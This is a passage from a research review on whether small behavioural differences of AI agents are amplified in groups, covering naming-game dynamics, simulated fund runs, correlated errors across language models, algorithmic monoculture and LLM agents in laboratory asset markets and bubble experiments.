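Here, x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, for example "my partner and I both said 'her' in each of the last five rounds". The left side is the rate at which that share changes. P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Because pairs form at random, an agent in state i meets one in state j with probability x_i x_j. Summing over all i and j gives the rate at which agents enter state k. The term −x_k is the rate at which agents leave state k, since every meeting updates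 an agent's memory.

The group is in a steady state when agents enter each state as fast as they leave it, so that

x_k = Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

for every k. Complete agreement on "her" satisfies this condition, because agents who remember nothing but "her" keep saying it. So does complete agreement on "his". To find out which of them would last, the researchers calculated whether a small disturbance, such as a few agents switching words, would grow or fade away.

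Most combinations of model and word pair fell into one of two situations. In some, only agreement on the favoured word was stable, so a group that agreed on the other word would drift away from it. In others, agreement on either word was stable, as with the two payment systems, but a large group with empty memories always started in the basin of the favoured word. There were a few exceptions. For example, neither agreement was stable for Llama with "less" and "more", and large groups kept using both words.

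The equation contains no random term, so a given starting point always leads to the same outcome. This is why the simulations became predictable once groups were large enough. The values of P_k depend only on how one agent responds to each memory, so a researcher who knows all those responses can calculate what a large group will do. This qualifies the idea that collective bias can't be predicted from single agents. The calculation was possible because the game has only two words and the agents have short memories. In a real market, agents can have so many different histories that nobody could list their responses to all of them.

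### Panic and calm in a simulated investment fund

Equilibrium selection has higher stakes in finance, where a bank or fund can fail simply because investors expect it to. Economists from the Bundesbank, Stanford, the European Central Bank and the University of Naples put AI agents into a model of such a run. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, describe a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom decide whether to take their money out early. Anyone who redeems gets $1 for certain. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them, which leaves less for those who wait. If n investors redeem and the fund must sell $1.25 of assets for every dollar it pays out, waiting is worth on average

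2θ × (50 − 1.25n)/(50 − n)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strong the economy is. If nobody else redeems, waiting beats redeeming whenever θ is above 0.5. If the other 29 all redeem, it does so only when θ is above about 0.76. Between these values, panic and calm are both equilibria. Redemptions are strategic complements, because each one makes waiting less attractive to everyone else.

The number of redemptions needed to tip investors into a run depends on the strength of the economy, θ. At θ = 0.55, an investor should redeem if at least 14 of the other 29 do. At θ = 0.7, the threshold is 27. The same small bias towards redeeming could therefore start a run in a weak economy and have no effect in a stronger one.

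Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investors. One kind was Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, keeping a running score for each action and usually choosing the action with the higher score. They played the game 500,000 times in each simulation. When the fund held shares that paid 2θ for certain, the algorithms coordinated well. In the middle range of θ, they all redeemed below a threshold and all waited above it.

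When the fund instead held bonds that paid 2 with probability θ and otherwise nothing, the average return was the same, so the equilibria were too. Yet the algorithms now redeemed even at values of θ where waiting was the best response whatever the others did, an outcome that isn't an equilibrium in the theory. Each time a bond failed, the score for waiting fell. An algorithm that then switched to redeeming no longer updated that score, so it was likely to stay too low. This is the same kind of learning trap as in the pricing example.

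However, the mass redemptions came largely from a substantial error that each algorithm would have made by itself, rather than from interaction between them. A single Q-learning algorithm with no other active investors also redeemed too often when the fund held bonds.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, report that LLM investors behaved differently. They never redeemed when the economy was strong, and the risk of bond failures made no difference to them. In the range with two equilibria, however, they failed to coordinate. Although the investors were identical and had received the same instructions, some expected the others to redeem and some expected them to wait. As θ rose, more of them expected the others to stay, so fewer redeemed.

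A split like this isn't an equilibrium. If 15 of the 30 investors redeem at θ = 0.7, each of them gets $1 but would have got about $1.26 by waiting. In a repeated game, they might notice this and switch to waiting. But investors who decide only once, during a crisis, can't adjust, so their initial beliefs determine the outcome and the basins of attraction have no effect.

The LLMs' beliefs became more alike when each investor received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ instead of the exact value. This fits the theory, which predicts that such private readings leave only one equilibrium, in which investors redeem if their reading is below a critical value. Given these readings, the LLMs mostly took the same action, while the Q-learning algorithms hardly responded to them. The experiments show that the type of AI and the information it receives can affect which outcome a fund ends up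 with. They had no human investors, so they can't show whether replacing people with either kind of AI would make runs more likely.

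## Whether individual errors cancel out in large groups

How far AI agents' errors cancel out in a large group depends on how much of the error they share. When one shopper pays too much for coffee and another pays too little, the price hardly moves. If agents' errors all cancelled out like this, a slight difference from human behaviour should matter less in a large market than in a small one. The opposite happened in the naming games, where larger groups were more predictable because random differences averaged out and left only the tendencies the agents shared.

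### Averaging and correlation

Suppose each of N agents makes an error that is zero on average and has variance σ², so that its typical size (the standard deviation) is σ. The correlation ρ between two agents' errors is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of all the errors is Nσ², plus ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

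variance of the average error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Only the term containing N shrinks as the group grows. The table shows the typical size of the group's average error as a percentage of a single agent's typical error.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 61% |
| 100 | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 55% |

If each agent's error has variance σ², the average error of 1,000 agents has variance 0.001σ² when the errors are independent and about 0.3σ², or 300 times as much, when the correlation between any two errors is 0.3. With that correlation, averaging over 1,000 agents reduces the variance only about as much as averaging over three or four independent agents.

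If individual errors don't average to zero, the part they share doesn't shrink as the group grows. Suppose AI shoppers overpay by $1 on average, and chance adds an independent variation of about $10 to each purchase. Anyone who checked a few purchases would probably miss the $1 overpayment. Across 1,000 shoppers, the chance variation in the average falls to about 32 cents, while the average overpayment is still $1.

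Errors that are correlated but zero on average push a market up on some days and down on others, while a shared average error always pushes it the same way. The multiplier 1/(1 − λ) applies to whatever error remains after averaging. People's errors don't fully cancel either, as the money illusion in Fehr and Tyran's experiments showed. Hadfield and Koh's claim depends on whether AI agents share more of their errors than people do, or share different ones.

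### When shopping errors leave prices alone

An AI agent that shops for someone can't know everything its owner wants, so it will sometimes buy the wrong things. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two effects of these mistakes. The owner gets less suitable goods, even if prices stay the same. The mistakes may also move prices, which then no longer reflect what people want. If each buyer has little influence on prices and the agents' mistakes are independent and zero on average, the mistakes don't distort prices, but the owners still get the wrong goods.

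Suppose 10,000 agents should each buy 10 units of something, and each is typically off by 3. If the errors are independent, total demand is 100,000 units, give or take 300. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, that margin grows to about 16,000. If each agent buys half a unit too many on average, demand is 5% too high however many agents there are. A higher price would then put off some buyers and attract more supply. This would offset part of the excess, as with strategic substitutes, but the extra supply would be of something people didn't want.

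Hadfield and Koh note that the conditions can fail, for example when agents favour certain marketplaces or are manipulated by a third party. It is also hard for errors to average zero when the choice is simply whether to buy. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 want a product, and every agent independently makes the wrong decision 2% of the time. About 20 of the 990 people who don't want the product get one anyway, and almost everyone who wants one still gets it. Demand rises from 10 to about 30 because the only mistake an agent can make for someone who doesn't want the product is to buy it.

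### Errors that lower the price

Distorted prices can also help buyers. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) models a single seller whose product costs nothing to make and whose consumers value it at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $1. The seller earns most by charging 50 cents and selling to half of them. In the model, someone can then raise what chosen consumers are willing to pay, at a cost that grows with the square of the increase.

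The plan that is best for consumers makes people who value the product at less than about 27 cents willing to pay exactly 27 cents. This adds so many potential buyers at that price that the seller cuts its price to reach them. About 93% of consumers buy, and their average gain roughly doubles, from 12.5 cents to 25, before subtracting the cost of the persuasion. The 25 cents is net of the losses of people who pay 27 cents for something they value less.

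The plan that is best for the seller uses the same power to raise the price to about 82 cents, so who benefits depends on who controls the distortion. Hadfield and Koh cite the model to show that a gap between what people want and what their AI agents choose can lower prices and leave consumers better off overall. But the model's distortions are precisely targeted, and independent random errors would not concentrate buyers at one price in this way.

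### How much AI errors overlap

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from tests with correct answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, their errors could therefore become both rarer and more alike.

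The overlap can be larger in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often produced a wrong answer anyway.

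*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares the errors of AI models with those of people. Nine models from seven companies answered questions such as whether one sentence followed from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the variance formula, their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding similar models could not raise that figure above 2.6. On two other sets of items, the nine votes were equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5 independent ones. Panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16.

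This suggests that models share more of their errors than people do, but the comparison favours people because Kohli counted the majority view of the 100 human annotators as correct. An error that most of them made would have been scored as the right answer, so people's errors can look independent on such a test even if they share a strong bias.

Mixing models from different companies has limited benefit. The most similar pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared pairs of models' verdicts on the same claims, which they read from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from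 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

How often two models are both wrong depends on their error rates and on how correlated their errors are. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both would then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one with a model that has the same error rate but a correlation of 0.26 would lower this to 8.2%. If the replacement accepted 25% of false claims, the figure would be 9.5%.

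The average correlation between pairs of models is also a poor guide to how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The exact ratio is uncertain because this was only 17 of the 330 problems. But in a market with many different models, all of them could still occasionally err at the same time, even if their pairwise correlations made this look unlikely.

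None of these tests measured errors in buying or pricing. Some problems are hard, which makes everyone's errors on them correlated, while shoppers with different tastes give each agent a different problem. People may also give their agents different instructions, which would spread out the agents' choices. However, copies of one model facing the same situation can have a correlation close to one. The largest Qwen model, for instance, answered 44.44 every time in the guessing game. A correlation measured on exam questions is therefore a reason to doubt that trading errors are independent, but it is not an estimate of ρ for a market.

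### Algorithmic monoculture

A shared source of advice can leave a group worse off even if it is more accurate than the advice it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of hiring. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The human evaluators make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

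Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks them correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in random order. The algorithm ranks them correctly 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own evaluator** | 5.29 | 5.08 |
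| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 5.70 | 5.20 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 5.20 each. They would have got 5.29 each if both had kept their evaluators. The pricing game has the same structure, with both firms charging Low although both would earn more at High.

The loss comes from the second hire. If a shared algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, whereas an independent evaluator at the second firm might. The best candidate goes unhired 13% of the time when the firms share an algorithm and 8% of the time when they use two human evaluators. A trial in a single firm would have shown only that the algorithm chooses better than a human evaluator, even though the two firms together do better with human evaluators.

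Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the runner-up on the same list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. One standard model of ranking errors always meets both conditions, but in another, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

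The losses in their examples are small. One is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that the firms' own choices always achieve at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that the advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Systematic bias in the advice is again much more dangerous than noise, because it weakens this guarantee, and with enough bias there is no limit to the loss.

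Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. But the overlap in rejections isn't all error, since 20 firms that ranked everyone perfectly for the same job would interview the same people and reject the other 75%.

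### Competing for a scarce resource

In some settings, agents do best when they make different choices from one another. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven AI agents compete for a shared resource, such as charging slots for electric cars. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back, without knowing how many agents it could serve. If the resource could serve every agent that tried, those agents gained a point and the others lost one. If it couldn't, the scoring was reversed.

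The agents ran six small language models from three families, released between 2019 and 2023. Each model predicted the next round's demand from the figures for recent rounds. An agent that followed its model was more likely to try if the model predicted spare capacity. In some versions, agents also learned from their results whether to follow the prediction or do the opposite.

Johnson compared agents that had diverse models and learning with agents that toss a biased coin, trying to use the resource with a probability equal to its capacity divided by the number of agents. When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the diverse agents overloaded it more often than the coin-tossers. When capacity was well above half, they hardly ever overloaded it. In the worst case, with one slot for seven agents that could also form groups, they overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds,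 whereas coin-tossers would overload it in about 26%.

This happens because agents who react to the same history in similar ways move together. If all seven agents choose independently, the variance of demand is proportional to 7. They often sorted themselves into two groups of three and one agent acting alone, which makes the variance proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. If all seven move together, it is proportional to 7² = 49.

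Johnson concludes that a mix of different models makes overload more likely when the resource is scarce and less likely when it is plentiful, but this depends on the comparison. Under scarcity, the mix did worse than the coin-tossers, which are independent by design and use a probability that already matches the capacity, which real agents would not know. The mix did better than learning agents that all had the same model, which performed worst because they could form a herd of seven. Johnson calculated the results for the coin-tossers and the identical learners mathematically instead of running them as LLMs, and no people played, so the experiment can't show whether human users would have overloaded the resource less.

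### What markets can correct

Market rules might limit the harm from errors, even shared ones. The best-known evidence for this is *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder. They replaced the people in a laboratory auction with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that buyers could not bid more than the good was worth to them, and sellers could not ask for less than it cost them. These markets achieved almost 99% of the possible gains from trade on average, about as much as markets with human traders. Without the restriction, random traders did much worse.

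The result shows that a group can reach a good outcome without clever agents. Random programs and people also scored about the same, so a market's efficiency can reveal little about how its traders behave. But every program knew exactly what the good was worth to its owner, and an AI shopper may get this wrong. Suppose an agent believes a product is worth $12 to the agent's owner, when it is worth only $8, and buys it for $11 from a seller whose cost is $10. The purchase obeys Gode and Sunder's restriction, but it destroys $2 of value even though the agent calculates a gain of $2.

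Laboratory asset markets test errors about value more directly. In *Do Biases in Probability Judgment Matter in Markets?* (1987), Colin Camerer used a task in which people tend to neglect the base rate, which is how likely something was before new evidence. The first cage held one red ball and two black ones, the second held two red and one black, and the experimenter used the first cage 60% of the time. Traders saw three draws from the chosen cage, then traded an asset whose value depended on which cage it was. If the draws were two red and one black, the probability that they came from the second cage was 57%, but someone who ignored the base rate would estimate 67%. Prices moved towards the correct value, with a small remaining bias that was smaller among experienced traders.

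Ananda Ganguly, John Kagel and Donald Moser found in *Do Asset Market Prices Reflect Traders' Judgment Biases?* (2000) that traders' neglect of the base rate did affect prices. Which traders set the price may explain why markets correct some errors and not others. If most traders think an asset is worth $7 and a few know it is worth $5, the few can sell only what they own, so the price can stay near $7. If most traders undervalue the asset, a few well-informed buyers with enough money can bid the price up to the right level. Correction requires some traders who don't share the error, and a market of identical AI agents may have none.

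Economic theory also gives a limited answer. A standard result is that if everyone in a competitive market chooses rationally, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Michael Mandler shows in *Irrationality proofness* that a single irrational consumer or firm is enough to break this result. This doesn't show that small errors are amplified, because an outcome counts as inefficient however small the missed gain is. If one shopper buys apples but would have preferred pears at the same price, the outcome is inefficient even if the loss is only a few cents.

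Mandler also shows that, however many agents are irrational, the rational ones can't leave the market and trade their own resources among themselves in a way that makes some of them better off and none worse off. Production can also stay fully efficient if the rational firms have technology at least as good as the irrational firms' and can expand without their costs per unit rising, because they then drive wasteful firms out of business.

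Competition can bankrupt a badly run firm, but a household that buys the wrong things doesn't go bankrupt as long as it stays within its budget. Competition may therefore remove an AI agent that runs a factory badly but not one that shops badly. Other people may even benefit from the shopping agent's mistakes. In Mandler's model without production, if rational consumers trade with irrational ones at all, cutting off that trade would normally leave at least one of the rational consumers worse off.

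## Asset markets and repeated price setting

Several research teams have tested groups of LLM agents in laboratory markets, under nearly the same rules as earlier experiments with groups of people. These experiments come closest to a direct test of Hadfield and Koh's claim, because they compare a human group with an AI group. Calculating an amplification factor also requires measuring the gap between one AI agent and one person in the same situation, which most of the experiments did not do.

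### Why some human markets drift and others explode

In the forecasting markets of Heemeijer and colleagues, human groups mostly settled near 60 within ten rounds under negative feedback, but drifted around it for much longer under positive feedback. In a 2008 experiment with a similar positive-feedback market, five of the six human groups produced very large bubbles. The peak price averaged about 790 across the six groups, while the fundamental value, the price that the asset's dividends justify, was again 60. The asset paid 3 per round and the interest rate was 5%, which gives 3 / 0.05 = 60.

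The two positive-feedback markets had the same price rule apart from the random noise: 20/21 × (average forecast + 3). But participants in 2008 had to forecast two rounds ahead instead of one. To see why this matters, suppose everyone forecasts the last known price plus b times its latest change. If x is the price's distance from 60, then

x(t) = (20/21) × [(1 + b) × x(t − 1) − b × x(t − 2)]

Price swings die out if b is below 1.05 and grow if it is above.

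| b | What happens to the price |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | Swings halve about every 3 rounds |
| 1.0 | Swings halve about every 28 rounds |
| 1.1 | Swings double about every 30 rounds |
| 2.0 | The distance from 60 soon grows by about 80% a round |

Someone who expects the latest change to continue at the same pace uses b = 1 to forecast one round ahead and b = 2 to forecast two rounds ahead. The same belief therefore causes the price to settle very slowly in the experiment with one-round forecasts and to diverge in the one with two-round forecasts.

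The table also shows that no single amplification factor can describe such a market. If people used b = 1.0 and AI agents used 1.1, their forecasts from the same prices would hardly differ, but the human market would eventually settle and the AI market would not. The difference between the groups would keep growing until the experiment ended or the price hit a limit, such as the cap of 1,000 on forecasts in the 2008 experiment.

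One careless person can move the average a lot in a group of six. Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans (2019) therefore linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to create groups of 92 to 104 people for *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments*. Prices still rose to more than ten times the fundamental value in two of the six large groups, while three groups stayed fairly stable. Individual errors did not cancel out in the groups with bubbles because people had come to follow the same trend.

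The experiment also tested whether a warning could stop a bubble. Once the price passed three times the fundamental value, each participant had a 25% chance per round of seeing a message that experts considered the market overvalued. People who saw it raised their forecasts by less than people who didn't. In six of eight small groups and one of three large ones, the bubble then burst before the price reached the cap.

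People also behave differently when they trade instead of only forecasting. *Bubble formation and (in)efficient markets in learning-to-forecast and optimise experiments* (Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz, 2017) compared groups that forecast prices, groups that chose how much to buy or sell, and groups that did both. None of the markets settled reliably at the fundamental value of 66. Groups that only forecast were the most stable, while some that did both had repeated bubbles that peaked above three times the fundamental value. Participants who did both also followed trends more aggressively. Their forecasts started from the last price, while those of participants who only forecast started from an average of the last price and their own last forecast.

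There is therefore no single human result to compare AI agents with. A fair comparison needs people who did the same task with the same forecasting horizon.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as forecasters

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran Heemeijer's two markets with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both since superseded. The agents received nearly the same instructions as the people and could always see all past prices. What varied was the number of their own earlier answers, including the reasoning, that they could reread.

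Both models reproduced the broad contrast between negative and positive feedback when they could reread three earlier answers. Under negative feedback, GPT-4 settled in 10 to 15 rounds, compared with about 10 for people, and GPT-3.5 needed about 25. Under positive feedback, GPT-3.5 swung widely, though more slowly than people did, and GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60. When GPT-4 could reread only one earlier answer, it didn't settle in either market. The number of answers it could reread, which a developer might limit to save money, therefore made more difference than replacing people with GPT-4.

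To compare individuals, they fitted a forecasting rule to each person and each agent:

forecast = α₁ × last price + α₂ × own last forecast + (1 − α₁ − α₂) × 60 + β × latest price change

The coefficients α₁ and α₂ are the weights a forecaster puts on the last price and on their own last forecast, and the remaining weight goes to the fundamental value. β measures trend-following and plays the same role as b in the calculation above. Among people, it averaged 0.67 under positive feedback and zero under negative feedback. GPT-4's values were close to these, but under positive feedback GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly than people did.

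People varied more than the models. Under positive feedback, one cluster of people started from the last price and another gradually adjusted their earlier forecasts. The models had no equivalent of the first cluster. The human markets also swung for longer than they would if everyone had a β of 0.67, so the average coefficient does not fully explain the group's behaviour.

One GPT-3.5 bubble ended more or less by accident, through random variation in one agent's output. Nothing in the price rule forces a rising price to reverse, and all six agents had been reasoning that the rise would continue. Then one of them forecast a price 2.5 lower than its previous forecast, even though its written explanation still predicted an increase. The rise stopped, and over the next few rounds the other agents began to forecast a decline.

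This experiment measured a group outcome for both people and AI agents, and the fitted rules come close to measuring individual behaviour too. In principle, one could feed the same prices into a human rule and a GPT-4 rule and calculate the difference between their forecasts. An amplification factor based on that difference would be a rough guess, though, because each rule describes how a participant reacted to prices that their own group had produced. People's trend-following also disappeared when the feedback changed, so it isn't a fixed trait that would carry over to another market.

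### Trading an asset with a known value

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, compared AI and human groups that bought and sold shares instead of submitting forecasts. Each trader began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each round, cash earned 5% interest and a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 30 rounds, the experimenters bought back every share for 14, a price the traders knew. The fundamental value of a share was therefore 14 throughout (the average dividend of 0.7 divided by the interest rate of 0.05).

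They ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market, and 19 markets with 342 people in total. The table converts the mispricing scores into a typical distance from 14.

| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People (average of 19 markets) | 20.7 |

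The average human price was 31 and the highest was 102. Prices with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o stayed close to 14. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and crash, while GPT-3.5 prices rose without crashing. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded below the fundamental value for much of the game, which human groups never did to the same extent. Newer models have replaced all of these models.

Here interaction seems to have enlarged a human error rather than an AI one. Hadfield and Koh's claim also applies here, since it concerns the difference between people and AI agents, whichever is closer to textbook behaviour. But the conditions differed in ways that could have made people less careful. The human participants had 20 seconds to place their orders and did a separate gambling task between rounds, while the models wrote down plans and insights that they could reread in the next round.

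Henning and colleagues also collected individual price forecasts. On average, GPT-4o's forecasts for the current round were too low by 0.04, and people's were too low by about 1.6. Each forecaster was predicting the price in their own market, and forecasting is easy when the price hardly moves and difficult in a bubble. The difference is therefore not a behavioural gap, and these figures can't be used to calculate an amplification factor.

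Later results from the same kind of market show that not all LLMs keep prices steady. Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested fourteen models over 20 rounds in *Dissecting AI Trading*. DeepSeek V3 kept the price almost exactly at 14, while markets of GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 were typically off by more than 10. Llama 3.3, a newer model of the same size as Llama 3.1, was off by only 0.2. A trading firm that upgraded from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 could thus have turned a market with severe bubbles into one with none.

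Agents across this whole range tended to expect recent price changes to continue. After a 10% rise, the average agent's forecast for the price ten rounds later was about 6% higher than it would otherwise have been. Models with steady prices also extrapolated, so extrapolation alone is not enough to predict a bubble. The calculation with b suggests that bubbles depend on how strongly a model extrapolates.

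Ouyang and Sui also found that the AI agents traded much more closely in line with their forecasts than human investors do. Surveys show that people often fail to act on their expectations, out of inertia or inattention. If an agent and a person both expect the price to rise by 5%, the agent may buy more, which pushes the price up further and strengthens the feedback. A test that compared only their forecasts would miss this difference.

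Prompts that told agents to avoid particular biases made bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged those biases made bubbles larger. But Ouyang and Sui had no human group. They compared their agents with people who did different tasks in other studies, so the experiment provides neither of the two numbers needed to calculate an amplification factor.

### Fifteen models in the 2008 market

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the forecasting task from the 2008 experiment. Each market had six agents and ran for 50 rounds. As in the original, agents forecast two rounds ahead and found out about the cap of 1,000 only if they tried to exceed it. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three rounds in a row.

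The table shows results for humans and for ten of the models. In each model's markets, all six agents ran on that model. The last two columns describe the first bubble in each market that had one.

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Average peak | Rounds to reach the peak | Rounds to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 6 | 204 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 430 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
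| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 425 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 255 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 187 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 145 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0 of 6 | 76 | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 60 | 66 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 6 | 61 | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | 60 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | 60 | – | – |

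The five models not shown had no bubbles either. Three of the fifteen (GPT-5 Mini and the two Geminis) forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. In the other seven without bubbles, most agents made systematic errors, but those errors didn't build up into a bubble.

Qwen3-14B behaved most like people overall, but its bubbles formed in less than half the time and took more than twice as long to deflate. In the calculation above, a price that starts 5 units above 60 reaches the cap after about nine rounds if everyone fully extrapolates the trend. The models that always produced bubbles took seven or eight rounds to peak, while people took nearly sixteen, which suggests that people extrapolated more cautiously.

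Economic theory allows for a rational bubble, in which the price's distance from 60 grows by exactly the 5% interest rate each round, so that holding the asset pays as well as holding cash. Four of the five human bubbles grew significantly faster than that, as did nearly all of Qwen3-14B's. Most of o3's didn't, so o3 and people could both produce a bubble in almost every market while forming expectations quite differently.

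Small changes to one model's setup affected whether bubbles formed. With its reasoning mode disabled, Qwen3-14B produced no bubbles in 40 markets. When the prompt encouraged it to look for accelerating trends, with reasoning mode still disabled, it produced bubbles in 52% of another 40. Stability did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. Weak models tended not to extrapolate strongly enough to start a bubble, and the strongest ones correctly calculated that the asset was worth 60. Bubbles came from models of intermediate capability that also made aggressive forecasts.

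To measure that willingness, Saxena and colleagues showed every model the same six prices, which rose from 53.65 to 67.47 at a slightly increasing pace, and asked for a forecast two rounds ahead. Repeating the last change twice gives 75.4, repeating the last percentage change twice gives 76.2, and relying on the fundamental value gives 60. Because the prices were fixed, the forecasts measure each model's individual behaviour, as is required to identify a behavioural gap.

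No people answered the same question, so the experiment has group outcomes for both people and AI agents but an individual measure only for AI agents. Researchers could collect the missing human measure cheaply by showing the six prices to a few dozen people. They would still need several price histories, because two forecasters who agree after a gentle rise may disagree after a steep one.

### Mixed markets and agents that adapt

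In single-model markets, every model except Qwen3-32B produced a bubble either every time or never. Saxena and colleagues then put six different models into one market: two that always produced bubbles on their own, two that never did but made systematic errors, and two that forecast 60. They ran this market 50 times, changing only the random seed.

About half of the runs had a bubble. In 12% of them, the price stayed relatively calm for the first 25 rounds and the bubble came later, so a quiet trial period would have been misleading. At a lower temperature, 11 of 20 runs still had a bubble. Henning and colleagues had also seen hints of this when one of their three markets with six different models produced a bubble and prices in the other two stayed near 14.

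Only two of the six models were prone to bubbles. If the two that started by forecasting 60 had kept doing so, the price couldn't have risen above about 655. It rose well above that, so those models must have changed their forecasts. To find out how, Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60, lost earnings as the price climbed, and switched to following the trend.

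| Sixth agent | Its earnings per round | Earnings of each Qwen agent | Rounds to reach the peak | Rounds to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

A perfect forecaster would have earned 1,300 a round. Gemini 3 Flash inferred how the other agents were forecasting and stayed a step ahead of them, which earned it more than its rivals and made the bubble shorter and sharper. It sometimes used the price formula, which was not in the instructions, so the experiment was probably in its training data. GPT-5 Mini blended the trend with the fundamental value for longer, which slowed the bubble, but it earned less than the other agents.

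Haltiwanger and Waldman's theory predicts the switch to trend-following for a sophisticated agent under strategic complements. The switch also weakens the hope that better models will stabilise markets. Gemini 3 Flash was perfectly stable among its own copies but made a market of Qwen agents more volatile. A firm that chose its agent by earnings would still pick Gemini over GPT-5 Mini.

These markets show that an agent's behaviour among its own copies can be a poor guide to its behaviour among other models. Because they contained only AI agents, they can't show what would happen if Gemini 3 Flash replaced one of the six people in the 2008 experiment. Saxena and colleagues tried only one market with six different models. Every market with five Qwen agents had a bubble, so some mixtures are predictable.

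### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

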